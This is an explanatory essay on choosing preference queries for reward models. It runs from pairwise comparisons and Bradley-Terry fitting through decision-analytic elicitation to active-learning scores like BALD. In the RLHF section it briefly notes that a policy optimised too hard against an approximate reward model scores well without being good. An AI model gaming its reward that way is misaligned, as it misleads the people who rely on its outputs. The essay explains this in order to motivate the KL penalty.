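# How preference queries are chosen: from adaptive elicitation to bulk comparison data in reward modeling

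## What is a preference comparison, and what can be chosen about it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it, such as a helpful answer or a backflip by a simulated robot. Usually people make these judgments by comparing two outputs, sometimes more, and indicating which is better. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any output a numerical score meant to predict what people will prefer. They then train the system to produce outputs that score well. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, the system being trained is called the policy.

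A query is one question put to a judge. In language-model work, it consists of a prompt and the responses to compare. Each comparison takes somebody's time. Early systems for learning preferences calculated which query would be most useful, but the teams that trained language models on human feedback mostly labelled large batches of queries chosen without this calculation. They could do so partly because of how much a reward model can learn from a single comparison, and partly because of which steps of the process a collector controls.

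### Why people compare instead of scoring

In principle, a score gives more information than a comparison. A rating from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, while a comparison yields one bit, and two ratings are enough to work out the comparison. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether this reasoning holds for people. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 workers per task. They randomly assigned each worker to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

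Workers judging distances between cities put them in the wrong order 46% of the time when they gave numbers and 17% of the time when they compared two distances directly. For the areas of circles, the rates were 18% and 6%. Some gaps were small, such as 31% against 29% disagreement over advertising taglines, but comparisons produced less error or disagreement on all seven tasks and were always quicker. Counting spelling mistakes took a median of 525 seconds when workers gave numbers and 144 when they compared. Shah and colleagues infer that people do not compare two things by silently scoring each and subtracting. Comparisons also avoid calibration problems, where one judge is stricter than another or grows stricter over an afternoon.

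Comparisons give less noisy answers, but each answer also carries less information. The same researchers worked out the best achievable error for both designs and found that it shrinks at the same rate for each as the number of answers grows. Collecting more data therefore doesn't change which design is more accurate. Comparisons are more accurate when their noise is low enough, which a collector can check on a few items with known answers.

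Comparisons can also be easier than scores for a neural reward model to learn from. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between clips one to two seconds long. They asked for comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than scores. They also ran a version without human inconsistency, in which a simulated judge supplied each clip's true score. Learning from comparisons still worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because rewards varied so widely in size that their exact values were hard to predict. On Atari, neither format was consistently better.

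AI judges show a similar advantage for comparisons. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports a test in which two AI judges assessed six candidate replies to each of 300 situations. Their verdicts correlated at 0.71 when they compared replies directly and at 0.36 when they scored each reply separately. The advantage depended on the trait, though. For quality, separate scores already had a reliability of 0.59 or higher.

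One drawback of comparisons is that each carries little information. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model can therefore credit the wrong feature of the preferred output. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) stresses that how much a comparison reveals also depends heavily on which items the collector pairs. Pairing a very good answer with a very bad one reveals almost nothing new, while pairing two strong candidates can be far more effective than rating them. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) identifies a simple setting in which a mix of ratings and comparisons gives more accurate scores than either alone on the same budget.

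### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of someone preferring A to B is A's share of their combined strength. If each strength equals e^r, where the score r can be any number, the rule becomes:

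P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance that A is preferred. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and comparisons alone cannot show whether an output is good in absolute terms.

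Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people made come out as probable. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the model scores A higher than B by 1. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, and the gradient on that gap is nearly three times as large when they pick B. So a comparison that the model already predicts with confidence changes the model very little, unless the prediction is wrong.

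*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual construction for text, a language model with a small added output layer that produces one number for a whole response. Real answers fit the formula only roughly. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability below 95% however large the gap in scores. Their judges could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the pair was dropped. Many language-model projects ask how strongly the judge prefers one response, on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that teams still commonly train only on which response won.

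### The RLHF loop

OpenAI's InstructGPT project illustrates the whole loop. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with GPT-3, a model trained to continue internet text, and fine-tuned it on answers that contractors had written, which gave them a starting policy that responded to instructions. They then gathered prompts, mostly ones that customers had typed into an OpenAI web page, and sampled several responses to each from their models. A contractor ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since an ordering of four responses implies 6 pairs and an ordering of nine implies 36. But the pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They therefore trained on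 all the pairs from one prompt together.

With the reward model fitted, they trained the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. From each score they subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = r(prompt, response) − β log(π_new(response) / π_start(response))

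Here π_new and π_start are the probabilities that the trained policy and the starting model give to the response, and β sets how strongly the reward penalises drift from the starting model. A response that has become ten times as likely as before training loses 2.3β. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy that optimises it too hard produces outputs that score well without being good.

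The team could then repeat the process, collecting new comparisons on the best policy so far and training a new reward model and a new policy. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons came from models they had trained on written demonstrations.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular shortcut, DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the log-ratio from the penalty above, multiplied by β, as the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, so training still pulls the policy towards the starting model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

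### What a collector can choose

Anyone who runs this loop settles five matters, deliberately or by default.

- **Which prompts.** InstructGPT's team largely took what customers sent, removed near-duplicates and allowed at most 200 prompts from any one user.
- **Which responses to pair.** The collector can take two samples from one model, mix several models, or search a larger pool for the pair that looks most useful.
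- **Who answers.** Contractors, ordinary users and other AI models (AI feedback) all serve as judges. InstructGPT's trained contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a careful choice of judge leaves a good deal of noise.
- **When to update the model.** The reward model and the policy can wait until all the labels are in, or change while labels are still arriving.
- **When to stop.** A budget usually decides. In principle a collector could stop once the value of information, meaning the expected improvement in a decision from learning one more answer, falls below the cost of asking.

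The choice of which items to pair matters even if the collector never estimates uncertainty. Shah and colleagues point out that the comparisons must link all the items into one connected network. If judges compare A with B and C with D, but never compare an item from one pair with an item from the other, no number of answers will show whether A beats C.

In passive collection, the collector chooses which comparisons to label without using an estimate of how useful they are. The simplest example is a random sample from a stored set of responses. The collector may still filter the prompts and train the judges.

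Selection by uncertainty changes the second item on the list, and sometimes the first. The learner ranks many candidate queries with a formula called an acquisition function and sends those with the most uncertain answers for labelling. The formula should measure epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove. A prediction of 50% can mean that the reward model has had too little relevant training data, or that the two responses are equally good, in which case another label would be close to random. Christiano and colleagues estimated epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on a different resampling of the same comparisons. They generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they meant to show to labellers and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most.

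Data can also change because training changes the policy's outputs, which has nothing to do with uncertainty. A collector who keeps sampling from the policy therefore gets different comparisons. Comparisons between outputs of the policy now being trained are called on-policy. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish the two effects, observing that a learner in RLHF both influences what data exist and decides which of them to label. Their catalogue of selection methods has separate columns for uncertainty and on-policy data, and one entry combines on-policy data with purely random choice.

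| | Uncertainty plays no part in the choice | The learner picks pairs it is unsure about |
|---|---|---|
| **Responses from a fixed source** | Label random pairs from a stored set | Search the stored set for disputed pairs |
| **Responses from the current policy** | Draw two fresh responses and label them | Draw many fresh responses and label the disputed pairs, as Christiano and colleagues did |

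The lower left cell is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a policy gets the prompt "Explain to a child why the sky is blue". The collector draws two responses at random, a judge prefers the shorter one, and training makes short explanations more likely. A week later the collector draws two more responses to the same prompt. Both are now short, so the judge chooses between them on clarity. The second comparison differs from the first because training has changed the policy, even though nobody calculated which pair would be informative. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formalizes this process. In each round, the prompt comes from a fixed distribution, the responses are independent draws from the current policy, and the label helps determine the next round's policy.

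Preference data can be collected offline, in batches or online. Offline collection gathers every label before training, so the fitted model has no influence on the data. Batched collection proceeds in rounds between training runs. Lambert describes contracts in which a vendor delivers human comparisons weekly for about six weeks, with the team hoping to see gains by the fourth or fifth. Online collection continues during training. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a cycle in which the current policy gives two answers to a new prompt, the pair is labeled, the reward model is refitted and the policy is updated. Christiano and colleagues ran these steps in parallel, so the policy did not have to wait for a person to answer, and their system asked questions less often as training went on.

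These terms describe when labels arrive, whereas "on-policy" describes which model wrote the responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts a pair as on-policy if it comes from the model being trained or from a recent checkpoint (a saved earlier version). Lambert reports an even looser usage that includes any closely related model. If a team samples responses from its starting model and labels them all before training begins, the data are offline but, at the first training step, entirely on-policy. Each later update moves the policy further from the starting model, so the labels describe its behaviour less well.

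## How did decision analysts choose the next question?

Decision analysts help people with hard choices, such as whether to have a medical test that carries risks of its own. Years before developers trained neural reward models, researchers in this field had worked out how to choose each question based on the answers so far, which is called adaptive elicitation. Their goal was easier than reward modeling because an analyst only has to find the best available action for one person, whereas a reward model has to score outputs that nobody has produced yet. Many of that person's preferences don't affect the choice, so the analyst can skip questions about them.

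Analysts describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how much the person values it. They judge an action by its expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An action with a 99% chance of an outcome worth 0.9 and a 1% chance of one worth 0.2 has an expected utility of 0.893.

### The standard gamble

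The usual way to measure a utility goes back to the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. The analyst gives the best possible outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The person then chooses between some other outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The analyst changes p until the person finds the two equally good, and that value of p is the utility of the certain outcome. Suppose a patient is indifferent between living with an illness and taking a pill that cures it 90% of the time and causes a painless death 10% of the time. Living with the illness then has a utility of 0.9.

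Each step is a comparison, but using a gamble also shows where the outcome stands between the two ends of the scale. This takes a series of questions for every outcome. People make most of their mistakes when p is close to their point of indifference, which is where the series ends. The final number also depends on how the analyst varies p, for instance by lowering it in small steps or by alternating between high and low values.

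### Why full interviews failed

A few gambles are manageable, but a group at Stanford University faced many more when it built a program to advise pregnant women on prenatal testing. The simplified version covered one condition, Down's syndrome, and two tests for it, chorionic villus sampling (CVS) and amniocentesis. Both tests can cause a miscarriage. CVS is more accurate and available earlier in pregnancy, but it carries a higher risk of miscarriage. Which test a woman should have, if any, depends on how she feels about a miscarriage, a termination, a child with Down's syndrome and the loss of a future pregnancy.

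*Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller 2013, first presented in 2000) described each outcome by five attributes: the test, the health of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy, what the woman knew about the fetus, and whether she could have another pregnancy. These combine into 108 outcomes, which the researchers cut to 66 by simplifying the list and removing the very unlikely ones. At about ten outcomes an hour, a complete interview would have lasted more than six hours. Practitioners also warned that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions, as people tire. In an earlier study, only 51 of 70 women finished an interview that covered 22 outcomes with two methods of measurement.

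Clinics often avoided the problem by assuming the same utilities for everybody, which led to the blanket advice that all women over 35 should have a test. But the decision required far less than a full utility function. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, first presented in 1998, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (2013) used 55 complete sets of recorded utilities to work out the best strategy for each woman. A strategy is a whole plan, such as having CVS and then amniocentesis if the first result is positive. Of the 18 sensible strategies, only four were best for anyone. The researchers grouped the women by best strategy and built a tree of yes-or-no questions that assigned a new patient to a group. In the two trees they printed, this took at most six answers for teenagers and at most five for 45-year-olds.

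### What an answer is worth

That tree was drawn up in advance to tell groups apart, and it came with no limit on how much a patient might lose by following its advice. To choose questions during the interview itself, an analyst can calculate the value of information, which Ronald Howard set out in 1966:

value of a question = expected utility of the best action after hearing the answer − expected utility of the best action now

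The first term is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose a person must pick one of three options. Option A is worth 0.6. Option B is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.8, and option C is equally likely to be worth 0 or 0.58. On average B is worth 0.55 and C is worth 0.29, so without more information the analyst recommends A. If the analyst asks about B, half the time the answer is 0.8 and the person takes B. Otherwise the answer is 0.3 and the person stays with A. The expected value rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so the question is worth 0.1.

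C's possible values are further apart than B's, so C is the more uncertain option. But asking about C has no value, because even at its best C is worse than A, so the person would choose A whatever the answer. A rule that selects the most uncertain item, as many acquisition functions do, would select the question about C first.

If answering a question about B costs the person more than 0.1 in time and effort, the analyst should recommend A straight away.

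### The prenatal-testing interview

Chajewska, Koller and Parr built an interview around this calculation in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000). Their program begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the utility functions that a new patient might have. The researchers could estimate the prior from medical centres' databases of other patients' utilities. Chajewska and Koller had found that the women in their database fitted best into three groups whose preferences had different structures. But 51 women were too few for such a detailed model to be reliable in the interview experiments, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as an independent bell curve.

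The program then finds the best strategy under the prior. Expected utility is a weighted sum of the utilities of the outcomes, so the program only needs the average utility of each outcome across all the utility functions the patient might have. It fills in those averages and works backwards through the tree of decisions and chance events, taking the best branch at each decision and the average at each chance event.

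Next it checks whether that strategy is good enough to recommend. For a strategy s, the expected loss is

expected loss(s) = average over u of [EU(best strategy for u, u) − EU(s, u)]

where u is a utility function the patient might have and EU(s, u) is the expected utility of s under it. The program draws many such functions from its current distribution, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how far s falls short. If the result is below a threshold that the analyst has set, the interview ends.

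Otherwise the program looks for the question with the highest value of information. Each question is a single standard gamble, so the program must choose both an outcome and a probability p. The answer shows only whether the utility of the outcome lies above or below p. There are infinitely many possible values of p, but most are useless. Suppose testing is the better strategy for women whose utility for some outcome exceeds 0.4, and not testing is better for the rest. A question at p = 0.7 would group women at 0.5 with women at 0.2, although they need different advice. A question at p = 0.4 would separate the women who should be tested from those who should not. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, when utilities are independent, the best p always lies at a point where two strategies are equally good. If n strategies could be best, the program has fewer than 2n values of p to check for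 each outcome.

After each answer, the program discards the part of its distribution that the answer rules out and repeats the cycle. The next question often concerns a different outcome, because the method doesn't require the exact utility of any outcome. A traditional interviewer would have stayed with the first outcome until reaching the point of indifference.

When utilities are correlated, their distribution after an answer no longer has a simple shape. The researchers proposed approximating it with a bell curve to choose questions, but using the exact distribution to decide when to stop. An error in the approximation might then lead to a less useful question, but it wouldn't end the interview too early.

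They tested the program on the recorded utilities of the 51 women, learning the prior from four fifths of them and advising the remaining fifth. Where the table gives a range, the figure varied with the mother's age. Losses are on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Threshold for expected loss | Average questions | Most questions | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
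| 0.02 | 5.9–9.0 | 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

An interview of two to nine questions is practical in a clinic, unlike one that covers 66 outcomes. The questions were also fairly easy. The first was 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13, and the average over 20 questions was 0.21. The program usually overestimated the remaining loss, so it tended to ask more questions than necessary.

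With the looser threshold, the advice left one woman 0.28 worse off, more than a quarter of the distance between the best outcome and death. The stopping rule limits only the average loss over everyone who might have given the same answers, so a patient with unusual preferences can do much worse. The experiment also took its answers from utilities already on file, so it didn't show how patients would cope with the interview.

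### Looking beyond the next question

The program also valued each question as if it were the last, a weakness its designers acknowledged. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, constructed a case in which this approach fails badly.

For example, suppose six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 and the other four at about 0.05, but the program doesn't know which two. It can choose one of six risky decisions, each of which leads to either of two neighbouring outcomes with equal chance, or a safe decision, which guarantees a seventh outcome worth about 0.75. The right risky decision would be worth 0.95, but under the prior each risky decision has an expected value of only 0.35, so the safe decision is the best choice before the program asks anything.

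If the program asks about one outcome in the ring and learns that the user values it highly, two pairs are still possible. A risky decision aimed at one of them is worth 0.95 if the guess is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, which averages 0.725, just under the safe option. If the user does not value the outcome highly, the best risky decision reaches only 0.5. Neither answer changes the recommendation, so the value of information is zero for every question, and a program that looks one step ahead takes the safe decision without asking anything. Yet at most three questions would identify the pair. Boutilier deducted 0.02 for each question, so the user would lose no more than 0.06 in exchange for an improvement of 0.20.

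Boutilier's solution was to plan the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for acting step by step when the true state of affairs is hidden. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout. At each step the program either makes a final decision or asks a question, which costs something and changes what the program believes. The value of asking is

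value of asking q = −cost(q) + γ × average over answers of V(beliefs after the answer)

Here V is the value of the best next action, whether that is making a decision or asking another question, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, a question's value can include the value of later questions it makes worthwhile. The interview ends when deciding now is worth more than asking anything else, so the model needs no separate stopping threshold.

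The model also allows for mistaken answers, at a rate Boutilier set to 3% in the experiments. Mistakes can quickly reduce the value of a question. In the example with options A, B and C, a question about B is worth 0.1 if the answer is always right. If the answer is wrong 20% of the time, the question is worth 0.05. At 40% it is worth nothing, because a favourable answer raises the expected value of B no higher than 0.6, which A already offers.

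Planning this far ahead took a lot of computing. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main stage of the calculation took about 3.3 hours on a desktop computer of the time. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each update in that stage took nearly eight times as long. The program could do this work before the interview, then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. But the values it used were only approximate, and Boutilier reported that it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. The ring of outcomes shows that looking one step ahead can fail completely, but the paper doesn't systematically compare how many questions each approach needs. Boutilier left that comparison to a longer version.

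### Doing without a prior

Both methods depend on a prior, and an analyst may not have a database from which to learn one. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, instead kept track only of which utility functions were still possible. Each answer to a gamble raises the lower limit or reduces the upper limit on the utility of one outcome. If C is the set of utility functions within all the current limits, then

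R(d, u) = EU(best decision for u, u) − EU(d, u)

MR(d, C) = the largest R(d, u) for any u in C

MMR(C) = the smallest MR(d, C) for any decision d

R is the regret of decision d, or how much the user loses by taking d instead of the best decision. MR is the largest regret d could have, given what the analyst knows. The analyst recommends the decision with the smallest MR. That smallest value is the minimax regret, MMR, and the user is guaranteed to lose no more than this by taking the recommended decision.

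Take options A, B and C again, but assume only that B is worth between 0.3 and 0.8 and C between 0 and 0.58. Choosing A could leave the user at most 0.2 short of the best option, if B turns out to be worth 0.8. Choosing B could leave the user 0.3 short, and choosing C 0.8 short. The analyst recommends A because its worst regret is the smallest. If the analyst now asks whether B is worth more than 0.6, either answer identifies the best option and the worst regret falls to zero. No answer about C would reduce the worst regret below 0.2.

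An analyst can stop once the minimax regret is low enough, or once no question seems able to reduce it by much. Choosing the question is harder because the analyst has no prior for judging which answer is likely. Wang and Boutilier tested three rules on simulated users bidding for goods in several auctions at once. The smaller problem had three goods, which gave 27 possible decisions and 8 outcomes.

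The most cautious rule picked the question whose less helpful answer would still reduce regret the most. In every run it stalled after at most five questions, because by then every question had one answer that would not reduce regret. The guarantee then averaged 0.8, which is nearly worthless. A second rule picked the question with the highest plain average improvement across its two answers, and lowered the guarantee to 0.18 after 40 questions. This rule could also stall, by repeatedly picking a question whose answer was already certain.

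The third rule weighted each answer by its probability, assuming all remaining utility functions were equally likely. It brought the average guarantee below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 within 40. The users' actual losses fell much faster, to under 0.1 after five questions and almost to zero after 20. Insisting on a guarantee can therefore mean asking many questions after the recommendation is good.

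Wang and Boutilier also tested a version that asked random questions. On the three-good problem, it beat the plain-average rule but not the probability-weighted one. With four goods, which made 81 decisions and 16 outcomes, it did worse than both rules. A poor selection rule can be worse than asking at random, and random questions do better when there are few things to ask about.

The weighted rule uses a probability distribution only to pick questions, so if the distribution is wrong, the user may have to answer more of them, but the guarantee still holds. The researchers tested this on a flight-planning problem with 64 outcomes, using simulated travellers with similar preferences. When the program had a rough description of those preferences, it reached zero actual loss within four questions in every run. When it wrongly assumed that all preferences were equally likely, regret still fell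 very quickly, whereas choosing questions at random did very poorly.

Benabbou and Perny later combined regret with planning several decisions in a row, in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*. Their program works backwards through a tree of decisions and asks questions at each one until the remaining regret is small. The analyst sets a tolerance for the whole plan, and the program divides it by the largest number of decisions on any path, so that the losses cannot add up to more than the tolerance. The program uses regret to decide when to stop, but it picks questions by a simpler rule. It takes the outcome with the widest range of possible utilities and asks about the middle of that range. This resembles choosing by uncertainty, except that the program considers only outcomes that could result from plans it has not ruled out.

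### The conditions for a short interview

All these methods assume that the answers come from one user whose preferences stay the same during the interview. A database of other people's utilities can supply the prior, but each answer then narrows down that user's utility function. This would not work with answers from several people, because if one person puts the utility of an outcome above 0.7 and another puts it below 0.4, no utility function satisfies both. A single user can also contradict earlier answers, a problem Wang and Boutilier left to later work.

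The analyst also has to know which decision the answers are for. Every calculation above starts from a list of available actions and the probability of each outcome under each action. If A were not available in the three-option example, the question about C would be worth asking, because C sometimes beats B. Without any list of options, the analyst could still see that C was uncertain, but not whether resolving that uncertainty could change the decision.

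Small outcome spaces kept the calculations feasible. The largest problem here had 108 outcomes, each described by a few attributes. Analysts handled larger problems by assuming more structure, for example that the utility of a holiday is the sum of separate utilities for cost, weather and hotel. Chajewska and Koller noted that simple sums rarely fit recorded utilities. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012, first presented in 2007), Braziunas and Boutilier allowed attributes to interact within small, overlapping groups. Most of their questions concern one group at a time, because people have trouble comparing outcomes that differ in more than five or six attributes.

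Finally, the program had to process each answer and choose the next question while the user waited. Chajewska and colleagues used distributions that were easy to update, and Boutilier did the slow calculations beforehand. Wang and Boutilier needed only simple calculations with upper and lower limits, but the number of calculations grew with the square of the number of decisions. This was manageable with 81 decisions, but they named scaling up as the most important problem to solve next.

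## How did active learning choose the next comparison?

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner chooses which examples people label. Like the decision analysts, its researchers wanted to ask few questions. The analysts valued a question by how much the answer would improve one decision, but most active-learning methods value it by how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about a model, such as a reward function, that may later serve many decisions. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) gave two reasons for this change in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. Estimating the losses from future decisions takes a lot of computing, and the learner may not know in advance what those decisions will be.

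The two aims can lead to different rankings of the same questions. In the earlier example, options B and C each had two equally likely values, so a learner that chooses questions only to reduce uncertainty would rate the questions about them equally, although only the one about B was useful to the analyst. But this learner would do better on Boutilier's ring of outcomes. Each question there helps show which pair the user prefers, so the learner would keep asking instead of stopping and making the safe decision.

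### Four ways to score a pair

Suppose the learner has several reward models that all fit the answers so far. It may have trained them as an ensemble or drawn them from a posterior, the probability distribution over possible models given the answers. Model m predicts that the person will prefer A to B with probability p_m, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities across the models.

The simplest acquisition function is predictive entropy, which measures how hard the answer is to predict:

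predictive entropy = h(p̄), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when the average prediction is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 90%, and zero when the answer is certain.

Volume removal comes from robotics. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, used it to learn how people want a car to drive. The reward for a trajectory, meaning one complete stretch of behaviour, is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars. The learner knows the features but not the weights. If people never made mistakes, each answer would rule out every set of weights that implied the opposite answer, and the best question would rule out half of those remaining. Because people do make mistakes, the method only lowers the probability of weights that fit the answer badly. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based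 Learning of Reward Functions*, give the score as the smaller of the amounts that the two possible answers would remove:

volume removal = min(average of [1 − P(A preferred)], average of [1 − P(B preferred)]) = min(1 − p̄, p̄)

Like predictive entropy, this depends only on the average prediction and is highest at 50%.

Ensemble disagreement instead measures how far the models' predictions are from one another, for example by their variance:

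disagreement = average of (p_m − p̄)²

Christiano and colleagues used a score of this kind for neural reward models. An older method, query by committee, has each model predict whether A or B is preferred and picks the pair on which the predictions are most evenly split.

Information gain is the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about which model is right. Houlsby and colleagues call their version Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD:

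information gain = h(p̄) − average of h(p_m)

The first term is the predictive entropy. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the learner knew which model was right. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which model is right.

These scores can differ sharply on pairs with the same average prediction. For example, every model might give A a 50% chance on one pair, while on another, half the models give A a 90% chance and half give it 10%.

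| | Every model predicts 50% | Half predict 90%, half predict 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 50% | 50% |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Volume removal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of predictions | 0 | 0.16 |
| Information gain | 1 − 1 = 0 bits | 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits |

Only the second pair is worth asking about. If the person prefers A, the learner's confidence in the models that predicted A with 90% probability rises from 50% to 90%, because they gave that answer nine times the probability that the others did. If the person prefers B, its confidence in the other half rises by the same amount. On the first pair, every model gave both answers the same probability, so labelling that pair would teach the learner nothing about which models are right.

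An even vote can be misleading too. If half the models predict 51% and half predict 49%, the vote is tied, but an answer would give only about 0.0003 bits of information.

Selecting comparisons by information gain relies on the models disagreeing where they lack data. If they all predict 50% for an unfamiliar pair because none has learned anything relevant, the pair scores zero even though labeling it might help.

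### Calculating information gain

The direct way to calculate information gain is to work out how uncertain the learner would be after each possible answer to each candidate question. With 500,000 candidate pairs, the number that Bıyık and Sadigh searched, this would take a million updates of the posterior. Houlsby and colleagues used the formula above because it gives the same result using only the current posterior. For each pair, the learner compares the predictions of models it already has.

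They tested BALD with Gaussian processes, a flexible type of statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The learner picked examples from datasets that were already labeled, so nobody answered questions during the experiment. For three preference tasks, the researchers turned tables of numbers into comparisons. BALD clearly beat random selection and was the best method overall. The next-best method, which estimated future losses directly, needed a median of 1.4 more labels to reach the same accuracy. It also took much more computing time and had access to the test inputs in advance, which BALD did not.

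Predictive entropy did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points, because it kept choosing those points even though their labels were random. On many of the real datasets it did as well as BALD, probably because they contained little noise. *Active Learning of Linear Embeddings for Gaussian Processes* (2013) states that choosing by uncertainty alone uses only the first term of BALD. The second term matters more for human preferences, where noise is common.

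### Tests with simulated experts

Not all of this work gave up the decision analysts' aim. In *APRIL* (2012), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted a robot to learn a good policy, and cared about an accurate model of the expert's preferences only as a means to that. Their robot shows the expert one new trajectory at a time, and the expert says whether it beats the best one so far. The program chooses what to show by its expected utility of selection, a formula from work by Viappiani and Boutilier on recommendation systems:

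expected utility of selection = average over w of max(w·u_new, w·u_best)

Here w is a possible set of preference weights, and u describes a trajectory by the share of time it spends in different states. A new trajectory scores well if it might be much better than the current best. Revealing something about trajectories that nobody would choose does not raise its score. Averaging over all possible weights took too much computing, so the program found one representative set of weights for each of the two possible answers and used those instead.

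The researchers tested APRIL on two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses over a 12-month cancer treatment, with a program that simulated the expert. On both tasks, APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to match a method that learned from an expert's demonstration. A general-purpose optimizer did not catch up in the time allowed. The researchers did not test random questions on these tasks, but they did on an artificial ranking problem. Their rule did better than random choice there, though its advantage shrank as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100.

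In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) compared questions chosen by active learning with random ones on four control tasks. Their program showed pairs of short clips that began in the same state, and a simulated expert picked the one closer to what a hidden target policy would do. The program used the answers to estimate that policy's parameters, without learning a reward function.

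They tested two ways of choosing questions. Query by disagreement draws a starting state and two policies from the posterior, and questions the expert only if the policies behave differently enough from that state. Expected belief change generates a set of candidate questions and picks the one whose answer should shift the posterior most. Expected belief change did slightly better on every task but one, and took about ten times as much computing. The random version drew its policies from the prior, so it ignored all earlier answers.

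On the hill-climbing task, the program needed more than 500 random questions to do as well as it did with 50 chosen by expected belief change. Choosing questions this way also helped a lot in balancing a pole on a cart. Many policies for these two tasks behave almost identically, so random pairs were often hard to tell apart and later questions tended to repeat earlier ones.

On the other two tasks, chosen questions were only slightly better than random ones. For the acrobot, a two-part robot that swings itself into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough to find the target policy, which left little room for improvement. In the bicycle task, every clip began with the bicycle close to upright, which made bad policies easy to recognise, and good policies were fairly common. The tenfold saving therefore occurred on only one task, and it depended on random questions being unusually poor.

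### Robots that questioned real people

Sadigh and colleagues' program built each question instead of selecting it from a list. It searched the continuous space of possible trajectories for the two that would remove the most volume. In a driving simulator, it learned the target reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not build them this way. The researchers then ran a study with real people.

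The search was too slow for most people to wait between questions. When Bıyık and Sadigh ran the same method on five simulated tasks, including driving and tossing a ball at a basket, each question took an average of 79 to 189 seconds. They therefore used batch-mode active learning, in which the learner chooses several questions at once and updates its model only after it has all the answers. With batches of ten, the average fell to about 4 to 6 seconds per question. Several people could also answer a batch at the same time if the aim was to learn a group's preferences.

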